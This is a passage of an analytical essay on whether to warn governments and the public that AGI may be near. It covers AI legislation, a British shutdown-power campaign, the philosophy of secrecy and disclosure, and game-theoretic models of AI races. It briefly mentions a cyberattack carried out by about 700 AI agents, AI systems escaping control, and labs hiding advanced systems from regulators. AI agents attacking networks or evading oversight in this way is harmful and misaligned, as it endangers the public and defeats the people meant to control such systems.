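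The clearest case of a legislature responding to the prospect of AGI itself is the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to work out policy for AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including AGI. Neither ChatGPT's popularity nor any present harm would lead Congress to ask for that. The act also required the committee to study what rival countries were doing to reach AGI, so it supports Karnofsky's fear that AGI will be framed as a competition about as much as it supports the hope that warning leads to preparation. The committee's report is due at the end of January 2027, and there is little basis for judging its work before then.

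California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier and asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) said they were uncertain whether people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but that if those people were, the consequences of doing nothing at that moment would be extremely serious. This argument depends on AGI, or something like it, being possible, but not on when it arrives, so someone who thought AGI was thirty years away could consistently have signed the bill. There were also other reasons to act, including developers' own findings that their models were getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons.

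So the belief that AGI is near clearly played a role in the Pentagon's case, was one influence among others in Britain, and was not needed in California. The British and Californian cases have also produced much more than the Pentagon's committee has so far.

### Which measures depend on the date

A simple inequality sharpens Clark's distinction between measures that help on any timeline and measures that depend on the forecast. Suppose a measure costs C, brings benefits B even if AGI does not come, and prevents a loss L if AGI arrives by some year, an event with probability p. The measure is worth taking if

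B + pL > C

A government that hires people who can test AI systems can use their skills immediately, for instance against fraud and cyber-attacks. A duty to report incidents helps regulators learn from accidents with today's models. For both measures, B may exceed C, in which case the value of p hardly matters.

Other measures have large costs and few benefits unless AGI is close. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) lists nationalising the labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning certain large models as steps that an imminent threat might make necessary but that would otherwise stifle useful research. Whether these steps are worthwhile depends heavily on the forecast. If p is 20%, roughly the chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the loss prevented has to be more than five times the net cost. If p is 50%, it has to be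 only more than twice. A credible announcement of short timelines is most useful to a government weighing such measures.

Some powers are a small burden to hold but very disruptive to use, such as a power to shut down a data centre in an emergency. Operators would have to install equipment and practise, but their data centres would keep running unless a minister ordered a shutdown. A low probability of AGI can justify having such a power, while the decision to use it would depend on what was happening at the time. British campaigners have spent much of 2026 trying to get a shutdown power introduced.

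### ControlAI's campaign and the shutdown clause

ControlAI, whose adviser García Martínez briefed many British lawmakers, is unusual in trying to take legislators all the way from hearing a warning to proposing a law. A forum post by lgonza and other members of the Torchbearer Community compares ControlAI's results with those of eight other British campaigns. The assessment is only loosely independent, because some ControlAI staff founded the community, the two organisations collaborate, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The post discloses all this and ends by recommending more funding.

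By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers, 125 had signed its statement on extinction risk and binding regulation, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work, mostly through some 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. In February García Martínez had put the share who agreed at one in three, so the two figures probably count different meetings. Meetings seem to have been far more effective than emails. Subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in only five to ten signatories.

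ControlAI gathered signatories quickly compared with other campaigns, though it was not the only fast one. It averaged about 94 a year. Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature bill, averaged about 45, and the People's Pledge for a referendum on the European Union won the support of 87 MPs in about twelve months. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gathered 412 MPs in three and a half years, or about 118 a year, but it had 120 to 150 staff and asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion on a subject they already knew well. If the figures are right, ControlAI's pace is impressive, because it started with no contacts and a subject few MPs had considered.

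A signature is a fairly early step towards preparation, however. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, but ControlAI had mostly won over backbenchers, who cannot pass a bill on their own. As lgonza and the other contributors acknowledge, the AI industry concentrated on ministers. Official disclosures for the fifteen months to the end of 2025 show at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry or its allies, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by nearly nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and these meetings are not directly comparable with briefings for MPs, but the people who draft government bills were hearing mostly from the industry.

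The campaign did produce a concrete proposal. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's input and sponsored by members of three parties. Computer Weekly called it a "kill switch". The amendment, as printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let ministers acquire the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. To use the power, they would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A minister who gave such an order would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Operators would have to hold regular exercises, and could go to the High Court if the government stepped in to enforce the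 rules. Ministers would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

Progress was slow. UK Parliament's official entry, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), still recorded no decision on 3 June. The clause was among many before the Commons on 16 June. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were asking the government for emergency powers of this kind, so the Commons had evidently not put them in the bill.

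Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links three amendments by Lord Tarassenko, on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, to the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 AI agents took part. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand how AI security incidents occur and stop them from happening again. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the government's amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models, and punish those who refuse.

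Campaigners put a proposal in front of MPs in March, an incident frightened people in July, and the government acted in October. The campaign may have prepared the government to act by giving ministers allies and a suitable bill before they decided to move. Or the incident may have been enough to produce the same result without the campaign. The second explanation has slightly more support, because the government's clause deals with cyber incidents and is not a version of Sobel's.

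Elle Smith objected mainly to how the government introduced its clause. It did so at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected a single Monday to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. Sobel's clause, by contrast, had been public for seven months and guaranteed a report to Parliament. A government that waits for an incident before it acts may prepare in a way that gives the public very little say.

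### Whether there is anything useful to do

In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee responds to Klein's interview with Buchanan by asking what taking AGI seriously would mean for policymakers. If nobody has an answer, institutions cannot use the extra time that early warning gives them.

This is less true than it was in early 2025, since governments can now copy a reporting law from California or a shutdown clause from Westminster. But Lee's question still applies to the hardest problems. No draft bill sets out what a country should do if AI replaces most office work in two years, or if a lab's own researchers can no longer tell whether their system is safe. Those who favor telling governments and the public can reply that people start looking for answers only once they think they will need them, and that finding answers takes years. The Pentagon's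 committee exists to do that kind of thinking, though it may not do it well.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contains an answer to Lee that does not depend on the forecast. It recommends resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from AI, whatever form the harm takes. Governments can fund defences against cyber-attacks, protect whistleblowers, collect reports of incidents and hire technical experts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is sensible on almost any view of AI's future, whereas trying to stop powerful models from spreading would concentrate control in a few companies and leave everyone else more fragile.

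People with short timelines can accept nearly all of this programme, but they doubt that it is enough. Resilience depends on having time to notice a harm, learn from it and repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be time because they think AI will spread through the economy over decades. If AI automates its own development within a few years, the first serious failure might leave no opportunity to learn. The dispute over policy therefore comes from the dispute over timing, and officials who have heard only one side can't tell how much their plans rely on slow progress.

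Dean Ball worries that governments will act too confidently. He opposed SB 1047 partly because he thought it would write early guesses about a poorly understood technology into law. Laws are hard to repeal, agencies look for reasons to grow, and rules designed around the models of 2024 might burden harmless software while missing whatever turned out to be dangerous. Amodei conceded much the same about 2023 and 2024. Regulation may also limit access to models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

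Legislators can reduce this risk by making early rules easy to revise. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions each year, and the Pentagon's steering committee is due to close at the end of 2027. Ball himself supported disclosure, which would do less harm than a licensing system if it proved to be a mistake. Waiting also risks bad rules, because ministers who legislate in the weeks after a frightening incident are at least as likely to write them as those who start early, and have less time to correct them.

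Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that raising awareness can backfire. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he wrote that much of what the AI safety community does, including its efforts to influence governments, looks to outsiders like an attempt to gain power, and that they push back. A warning can create opponents who would otherwise have paid no attention. The lobbyists who changed minds on Capitol Hill in 2024 were partly responding to people who had already warned about AI.

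Ngo thought that informing the public was much less likely than other work to look like a bid for power, because it gives outsiders information they can use as they like. His argument therefore counts mostly against private briefings that ask officials to adopt the briefers' plan. ControlAI does some of each, since it briefs lawmakers privately and then asks them to take a public position.

### What a false alarm costs

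Marcus was also replying to Klein's interview with Buchanan, and put the chance of AGI within two or three years at almost zero. Much of his essay is about what governments do if they believe such a date and it turns out wrong. He argued that export controls on chips and huge investments in data centres rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was close and that language models would lead to it. If that assumption was wrong, the United States might have wasted vast resources on the wrong technology while neglecting research into alternatives. Buchanan thought the export controls made sense regardless of the date, so an official could accept Marcus's scepticism about timing without agreeing that the controls depend on it.

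Writing about a manifesto that predicted AGI by 2027, Trent Kannegieter warned that leaders who believed a race for national survival would end in three years could justify almost anything to win it, as Americans had used the domino theory to justify coups and a war in Vietnam. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* argues that policymakers are already too eager to please companies that promise AGI, and that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it." On this view, officials believe the forecast too readily, and more warnings would make matters worse.

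Mistaken reassurance is harmful too. In August 2024 Kannegieter supported his doubts by citing ARC, a test of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and humans averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version. That doesn't prove the manifesto right, since a system can solve puzzles and still fall well short of AGI. But a minister who had postponed all preparation because models could not do such puzzles would have lost two years. Kannegieter didn't recommend that, and said a longer timeline would let people prepare more effectively. Klein's window for AGI runs until March 2028.

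The other harm of a false alarm is that people stop listening. Forecasters can limit this by stating a probability instead of a date, at least with listeners who reason carefully. Say a minister trusts two advisers equally, and one gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance while the other gives it 2%. If 2030 passes without AGI, her confidence that the first adviser is the better forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 45%, because he had said AGI probably wouldn't arrive by then. If he had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%. She can also use a probability in the comparison of costs and benefits, which she can't do with a date alone.

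Listeners turn probabilities back into dates, as Blumenthal did at the 2023 hearing. Kokotajlo's best-known scenario has 2027 in its title, though his median is now later. If 2027 ends uneventfully, many people will say he was wrong, and few will look up his probability distribution. No single outcome can prove a 20% forecast wrong, however, so a sceptical legislator may see it as a way of avoiding blame.

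A forecaster can meet that complaint by also making several forecasts that come due earlier. The expert panel's prediction about the longest software task AI would complete by the end of 2026 is one example, since it had a number, a deadline and a public measurement. A legislator who doubts a forecast for 2030 can first check how the forecaster did on a dozen such questions. If she also says in advance which results would lead her to push the date back, officials can see when to hold off on measures that make sense only if AGI is close.

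## Whether people have a right to be told

People might be entitled to hear that AGI may be near even if hearing it doesn't help them prepare. The legitimacy strand of the argument depends on that entitlement. Political theorists have written a great deal about what governments may hide from citizens and who deserves a say in a decision. Most of this work concerns states, so applying it to a company takes some care, and applying it to a private person with an opinion about the future takes more.

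### Kant's publicity test

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour to connect its own territory. If it announced this principle, the small states would unite against it, so it has to keep the principle secret. Kant took this as a sign that the plan is unjust.

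The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the publicity test can show that an action is wrong but not that it is right. The test applies to the principle behind an action, not to the details, so police can hide the date of a raid on the mafia as long as they could openly admit to a policy of surprise raids.

Keeping quiet about short AGI timelines can pass Kant's publicity test, which rejects a maxim if announcing it would defeat its purpose. Karnofsky published his reasons for not publicising short timelines, and doing so did not defeat his purpose. A narrower maxim, such as "I expect AGI by 2030 and I am keeping it to myself", fails because announcing it reveals the forecast. This is a general weakness of the test, since a maxim is more likely to fail the more narrowly it is worded, and Kant gave no rule for how narrow the wording should be.

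The philosopher David Luban suggested a partial remedy, which the encyclopedia endorses. Under his proposal, failing the test counts against a maxim only if the people who would frustrate it would have at least partly good moral grounds for doing so. If a forecaster keeps quiet because investors and defence ministries might rush to build AGI, their rush would not be a moral objection to her silence. Failing the narrow version of the test therefore doesn't show that she is doing anything wrong.

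Whether people have a right to be told about a working system depends on whom the lab is hiding it from. Kokotajlo expected the leaders of a secret AGI project to fear rivals, a public backlash and a government order to stop. A lab can openly say that it withholds details to keep competitors from copying its work, but if it said that it was hiding its best system to avoid government intervention, officials would have good reason to intervene and would do so. The same secrecy can serve both purposes, and a lab that has both will naturally mention only the competitors.

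Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, rejected Kant's approach. He thought it could be right to teach one group openly what it would be wrong to teach another, if most people would misapply the lesson. That is close to the case for telling only a few careful officials about AGI. Sidgwick added that people who hold this view should keep the view itself fairly secret, which Karnofsky didn't argue for.

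### Secrets the public has agreed to

Some public policies work only if parts of them stay hidden. Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argued that the best reasons for such secrecy often rest on the same democratic values as the case against it. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two conditions for such secrecy in Thompson's essay. The secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that citizens know what kinds of secret their government keeps and can decide whether to allow them.

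Thompson had already spelled out the idea with Amy Gutmann. In their version, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards.

A country could apply this test to a working system by passing an open law. The law might let labs keep model weights and training methods secret, but require that an independent body inspect any system above a certain level of ability and that the public be told within three months that the system exists. A lab that hid AGI altogether would fail the test, because citizens would not know there was a secret to make rules about.

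A forecast is harder to divide into a public policy and private details. Citizens would need to hear a forecast such as "AGI might arrive by 2030" before deciding which secrets to allow. A government that classified its own forecast would therefore violate Thompson's condition more plainly than one that classified a model's weights. The condition doesn't directly apply to a private forecaster, because she isn't carrying out a policy on anyone's behalf.

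Rahul Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, doubts that the condition can restrain a government that wants to evade it. Nobody can judge in public how much harm disclosure would do without disclosing the secret, so the executive has to judge, and Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Over half a century, American officials repeatedly refused requests for even the most general facts about the intelligence budget. Labs pose the same problem, because a lab usually knows far more than anyone else about what its unreleased model can do, and so about what disclosure would risk. The inspecting body in the imagined law would help only if it could examine the system without relying on the lab's description.

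### A say for everyone affected

The public's claim to a say in AGI usually rests on the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray state it as the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to people's wish for a say in whatever significantly affects their lives.

Deciding who counts as affected is harder. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that the question is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to including everyone in the world on every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that this is the only coherent reading of the principle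 but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

A worldwide electorate seems less absurd for AGI than for most decisions, since a system that escaped control in California could kill people in Kenya. But the all-affected principle doesn't automatically give everyone affected an equal vote. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's vote should count for more the more a decision affects her, because the principle's purpose is to let people shape their own lives. By that reasoning, votes should be roughly equal if AGI might kill everyone, but if it mainly threatens jobs, a 25-year-old translator's vote should count for more than a retired translator's.

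A lab could object that it isn't making a public decision. Someone who opens a restaurant affects the restaurant across the street but doesn't owe its owner a vote. Angell and Huseby leave open whether the principle covers companies. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) examine a rival principle that gives people a say in making the laws they are subject to, though they find problems even with its best version. Under that principle, citizens may vote on AI legislation but have no direct say in a company's research, because the company isn't making laws.

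The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that building AGI is more like a public decision than like opening a restaurant. Lazar and Pascal argue that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention. That is a reasonable ground for treating it differently, though accepting it means taking the builders' ambitions fairly seriously.

If this step in the argument holds, it is a stronger reason against concealing a system than against withholding a forecast. A lab that hides AGI has already made a choice for everyone and is preventing them from influencing what happens next, whereas a forecaster who keeps quiet at most makes it harder for people to use a say that someone else is obliged to give them.

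### Ministers, companies and private researchers

Ministers have the clearest duty to tell the public. Mokrosinska describes the right to know as a right that individuals hold against a government. Citizens delegate power to their representatives, and need to know what those representatives are doing in order to hold them to account. She also defends some official secrecy, arguing that citizens can authorise a policy without knowing its contents if they know the rules under which officials make it and have some way to enforce them. A minister could use this argument to justify withholding the technical details in a briefing on AGI, but would find it much harder to justify hiding that the government was planning for AGI.

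Companies can't use Mokrosinska's defence, because citizens never gave them authority to rule. For the same reason, citizens can't inspect a company's files as they might a ministry's. A company's duty to disclose has to come from the danger it poses to others. American law offers a precedent: since 1986 it has required companies that store hazardous chemicals to tell local emergency planners and fire services. That duty covers chemicals already on the site, not a company's guess about what it may invent, so it supports disclosing a working system more than a forecast. A forecast matters more if the lab is using it to decide how fast to build, because it is then one of the lab's reasons for putting others at risk.

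A private researcher can make a strong case that she doesn't owe the public her forecast of when AGI will arrive. She holds no public office and puts nobody in danger by having an opinion. Freedom of speech ordinarily includes the freedom to say nothing. A duty to publish would also extend, absurdly, to every historian who privately expects a war and every economist who expects a crash. Other people have already published forecasts that AGI is near. And if she sincerely believes that publishing hers would make a dangerous race worse, she has a moral reason to keep it to herself.

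One reply is that ordinary people sometimes have a duty to warn. A hiker who sees a crack in a dam should call the police, even though she is neither an engineer nor an official. But she has that duty because warning them is easy and very likely to help. A forecaster has weaker evidence than the hiker, and her warning might do harm. The duty to warn therefore depends on whether early notice leads to useful preparation, so it doesn't independently support the legitimacy strand.

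A better reply is that many of these people were not purely private citizens, because they advised officials, drafted policy or worked for labs. An adviser who hides when she expects AGI is shaping a public decision on grounds the minister can't examine. Leahy and Alfour's complaint about tactical silence therefore applies much better to her than to a mathematician who never speaks to officials.

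*Making the Ideal Real* finds a somewhat broader duty in Kant's moral philosophy, a duty not to keep one's maxims secret, which would bind private people too. But a maxim is a principle of action, whereas a forecast of when AGI will arrive is a belief, so a researcher could satisfy the duty by saying openly that she withholds some forecasts and why. On balance, she probably has no general duty to volunteer a date, but she does have a duty not to mislead people who ask and to be candid with anyone she advises.

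### Three ways of telling people

Suppose a lab tells only the head of government that it expects AGI within a year. That is better than telling nobody, because she has the power to act. But she can then defend almost any measure by citing evidence that voters can't see. Sagar gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a US attorney general, who claimed that warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful" against terrorism but said he couldn't give examples because the programme was classified. A leader could defend exempting a lab from safety rules in the same way.

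An official might sincerely think secrecy was necessary. The Blog of the APA (2026), a philosophy blog, describes how Polish leaders helped with America's secret rendition of terrorism suspects because they saw the American alliance as protection against Russia. Necessity alone doesn't make such a decision legitimate, since the public cannot hold officials to account for decisions it doesn't know about. Jeremy Bentham proposed reviewing secret decisions once publicity could no longer do harm. That works tolerably well for an old spying operation, but if a few people used AGI to seize power, or lost control of it, there might be nobody left able to hold the review.

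If the lab briefs the legislature in closed session, more people can question the claim, and they can pass laws and approve budgets. Sagar is still sceptical, because members of a secret committee can't go public on their own. The committee's majority can protect the leader if it belongs to her party, or release whatever embarrasses her if it opposes her. The executive can also keep information from the committee. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, including Ron Wyden, learned of the warrantless surveillance from the news.

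Alexander Hamilton assumed that a legislature would always contain at least one member honest enough to alert the voters, but closed sessions forbid members from doing so. Sagar concludes that democracies end up depending on leaks, and therefore on the courage of individuals. The lab employees who signed the 2024 open letter were in much the same position. Closed briefings are reasonable for dangerous specifics, such as how a model broke into a power grid, but they are a poor substitute for telling voters that AGI may be near.

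Finally, suppose a government tells everyone but leaves them no decision to make. Sunak's 2023 speech came fairly close to this. The government hides nothing, so it meets Kant's condition, but it fails Thompson's condition and the all-affected principle because people have no influence. Lazar and Pascal make a similar complaint about labs that invite the public to comment on their models. They write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever asks for the input has already set the agenda.

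The news would still be useful to the people who heard it. Mokrosinska considers the argument that people need information to act autonomously in any part of life, not only in politics. A student choosing between a translation degree and a nursing course can use a forecast about AGI even if she has no power over the outcome. People who know about a decision can also organise, protest and vote, so a government that tells everyone may find it hard to keep them out of the decision. For that reason, people who care about legitimacy should prefer telling the public to holding a closed briefing, even though the briefing gives more immediate power to those who hear it.

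### Whether people want a say

The best-known poll on the subject appeared with the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, paid for the poll of 2,000 US adults. Sixty-four percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

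The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never accept it. "Proven safe" is also an easy condition to favour, here and in the British poll that ControlAI paid for, because the question leaves out what people might lose by waiting. Above all, a respondent could give either answer and still be happy to leave the decision to scientists or Congress. The poll is therefore weak evidence that Americans want to set limits themselves, although it is good evidence that they want limits.

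A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, came closer to the question of control. About six in ten Americans said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But someone thinking of job applications or medical records could say that without having any view on AGI. Pollsters could learn more by asking who should decide whether to build AGI, with companies, elected governments, an international body and a public vote among the answers.

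Even a clear result would not settle whether people have a right to be told. People who skip elections keep the right to vote. Similarly, if most people were indifferent to AGI, that would not remove the claim of those who cared to be told about it.

### The AI Now Institute's objection

The argument so far depends on the assumption that telling people AGI may be near gives them more power over it. The AI Now Institute argues that such talk often takes power away from them. Companies that need enormous investment constantly claim that AGI is imminent, which makes their present course look inevitable because if one firm doesn't build AGI, another supposedly will. Governments can use this as an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does to their citizens.

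The Institute says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people were not set up to solve climate change anyway and that AGI had a better chance. Officials who accept this kind of reasoning no longer need to compare AGI with other ways to spend money. The Institute recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan, and that the program failed even by its own standards.

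Talk of AGI also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know how software affects patients, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. If officials expect a machine to transform every occupation soon, they may defer to the people who build it and treat workers only as people affected by the change, though they could help decide how it happens.

The Institute applies the same criticism to people who warn of catastrophe. It argues that by describing AI as all-powerful, they encourage adoption, strengthen the industry, feed the idea that America must keep the technology from China, and narrow the debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower. Karnofsky feared much the same thing, although he thought AGI might really be near and the Institute thinks the claim is mostly marketing.

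To show how contested the claim is, the Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates a year and a half of rapid progress, and a researcher could doubt that scaling is enough yet expect someone to find the missing idea soon. Still, officials who relied only on the labs would have missed a good deal of expert doubt.

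Defenders of telling people can answer much of this by distinguishing between repeating a company's claim and giving people the means to judge it. A legislator who is told just that a lab expects AGI by 2027 can only decide whether to trust the lab. She could judge the claim itself if she also heard how far careful forecasts differ and why, and what each speaker stands to gain. She could question executives under oath, as Hogarth proposed, and then hear from the AI Now Institute. Having done so, she might reasonably decide that the claim was hype.

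This deals fairly well with the worry about deference but less well with the worry about attention, because a committee that spends a year on AGI, however rigorously, has less time to examine software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits today. Advocates can reduce this conflict by favouring measures that help with both AGI and current harms, such as compulsory incident reports, but they can't remove it.

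Companies would go on telling investors and politicians that AGI is near even if no one else discussed it, and the public would then hear about it mainly from people with something to sell. The Institute has shown why independent experts should not simply repeat the labs' claims, but it hasn't shown that citizens would be freer if those experts said nothing.

### When an informed public chooses to race

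Suppose a country debates AGI thoroughly. Voters hear about its dangers as well as its power, and a clear majority wants to build it as fast as possible to beat a rival. A campaigner who opposed the race can keep arguing against it, but she can no longer say that a few companies imposed the race on everyone.

The vote still would not make the race right. Kant's test only rules actions out, so a country that races openly has avoided just one way of being wrong. A majority can accept a danger for itself, but its consent doesn't cover the minority who voted no, or people in other countries, who would share the risk without having voted. On Goodin's reading, people in those countries were entitled to a say. Angell and Huseby tie their own case for autonomy to the equal moral worth of persons, which they think forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme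 cases.

It is harder to say what someone should do if she foresees this result before the debate begins. Sidgwick would let her keep quiet if silence made a disaster less likely. A democrat will answer that she is one of billions of people affected and has no right to decide for the rest. But the people abroad whom the race would endanger have an interest in her silence as well as a claim to the truth. Her choice has to depend partly on how much speaking out would change the outcome. If the country was going to race anyway, her silence would protect nobody and keep the people abroad uninformed.

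## Whether telling speeds up the race

The argument's last premise is that warning people about AGI adds little to a race already under way. How much a warning adds depends on what its audience already knew. Four audiences could speed up development if they took the warning seriously: rival labs, investors, the speaker's own government and foreign governments. The premise may hold for only some of them, because a forecast that is familiar to a lab can still startle a defence minister.

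### What rival labs could learn

An outsider who says that AGI may be near tells a frontier lab almost nothing new, because its leaders are trying to build AGI and many of its staff expect it within years. They don't know how far ahead their competitors are or which methods got them there. The dispute in the comments on the forum copy of the AI Futures Project essay on training AGI in secret was about this kind of knowledge.

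The commenter who thought disclosure would help other American labs was objecting to Kokotajlo's proposals that companies publish their best internal test results, let thousands of outside researchers use unreleased models, and let employees discuss them freely. After someone replied that the important question was how disclosure would affect spending on safety, the commenter listed considerations on both sides. Sharing might speed up the whole field, or it might slow it down because companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries that rivals will soon copy. Labs that guard their secrets well may also take safety most seriously, in which case compulsory openness would hurt them most. The commenter was sympathetic to the view that transparency would probably increase safety spending, but put the chance that public pressure would reduce it on balance at 2% to 20%.

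Another participant doubted that there was much to leak. They argued that everyone knows what AI still does badly, such as remembering things and working on long tasks, so an engineer who heard that a rival was several months ahead would guess that it had improved on those. But the engineer still wouldn't know how the rival had done it, so there seems to be more to leak than this participant thought. An outsider's forecast doesn't reveal which problems a rival has solved or how it solved them.

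### What investors could learn

A participant in the same thread thought that investors and people in the industry "basically know what is happening". That is probably true of the labs' backers. But bond yields suggest that most investors did not expect AI to cause an economic boom or a catastrophe, so a convincing forecast could bring in new money.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's career shows how directly this can happen. In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund of the same name, and a year later it was managing more than $1.5 billion. However, a fund that buys shares from other investors does not pay for training runs, and $1.5 billion is small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that Clark expected the industry to spend in a year. Most of that money followed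 successful products, which investors could judge without trusting forecasters. ChatGPT gained tens of millions of users within weeks of its launch in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI the following January.

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that spending on AI development doubles every year and that AGI arrives when spending reaches some fixed level. If a warning permanently raises spending by a fraction x, it brings AGI forward by

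log₂(1 + x) years

An extra 10% in spending would bring AGI forward by about seven weeks, while a doubling would bring it forward by a year. The real effect would be smaller if chips or electricity were scarce, because some of the extra money would only raise their price. A few excited investors would probably matter much less than a government that decided to double the national effort.

### Two models of a race

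A warning could also make a race more dangerous without making it faster, if competitors responded by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how information affects the precautions competitors take.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

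Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because weak teams skip precautions to make up for their weakness. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk rises to 42%, because a leader with a close rival skips precautions to stay ahead.

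However, more information can also reduce the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know each other's. When losing is less bad, a team that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

In this model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They consider two states competing for a powerful military technology, and calculate the chance that state i beats state j as

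P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is how decisive the race is. If m is 1, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time. If m is 6, it wins 77% of the time, and if m is 20, 98%. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, states have a strong incentive to buy one by giving up some safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when two states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart and recklessly if they turn out to be close. The second effect is larger only when the race is very decisive. In the case they illustrate, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below.

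Both models are about knowing how capable the competitors are. A forecast that AGI is near gives people a different belief, that there is a prize worth racing for, which the models already assume. The models leave out decisions to enter the race, spend more to go faster, or pass a law that binds every competitor, so they can't be used to estimate how much a forecast would speed up development or how much good a warned government could do.

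One way a forecast could reduce caution is by attracting new competitors. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%, and with five teams the risk is 60%. A forecast that persuaded one more government to start its own programme could therefore do much more damage than one that only confirmed what two existing labs believed.

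A well-argued forecast might also help AI researchers learn their own capabilities, which makes them less careful in the model Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were effectively ignorant of their capabilities at the time, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A convincing explanation of how to reach AGI would reduce that ignorance, but a bare date reveals much less, and the labs of 2026 learn how hard AI is mainly from their own experiments.

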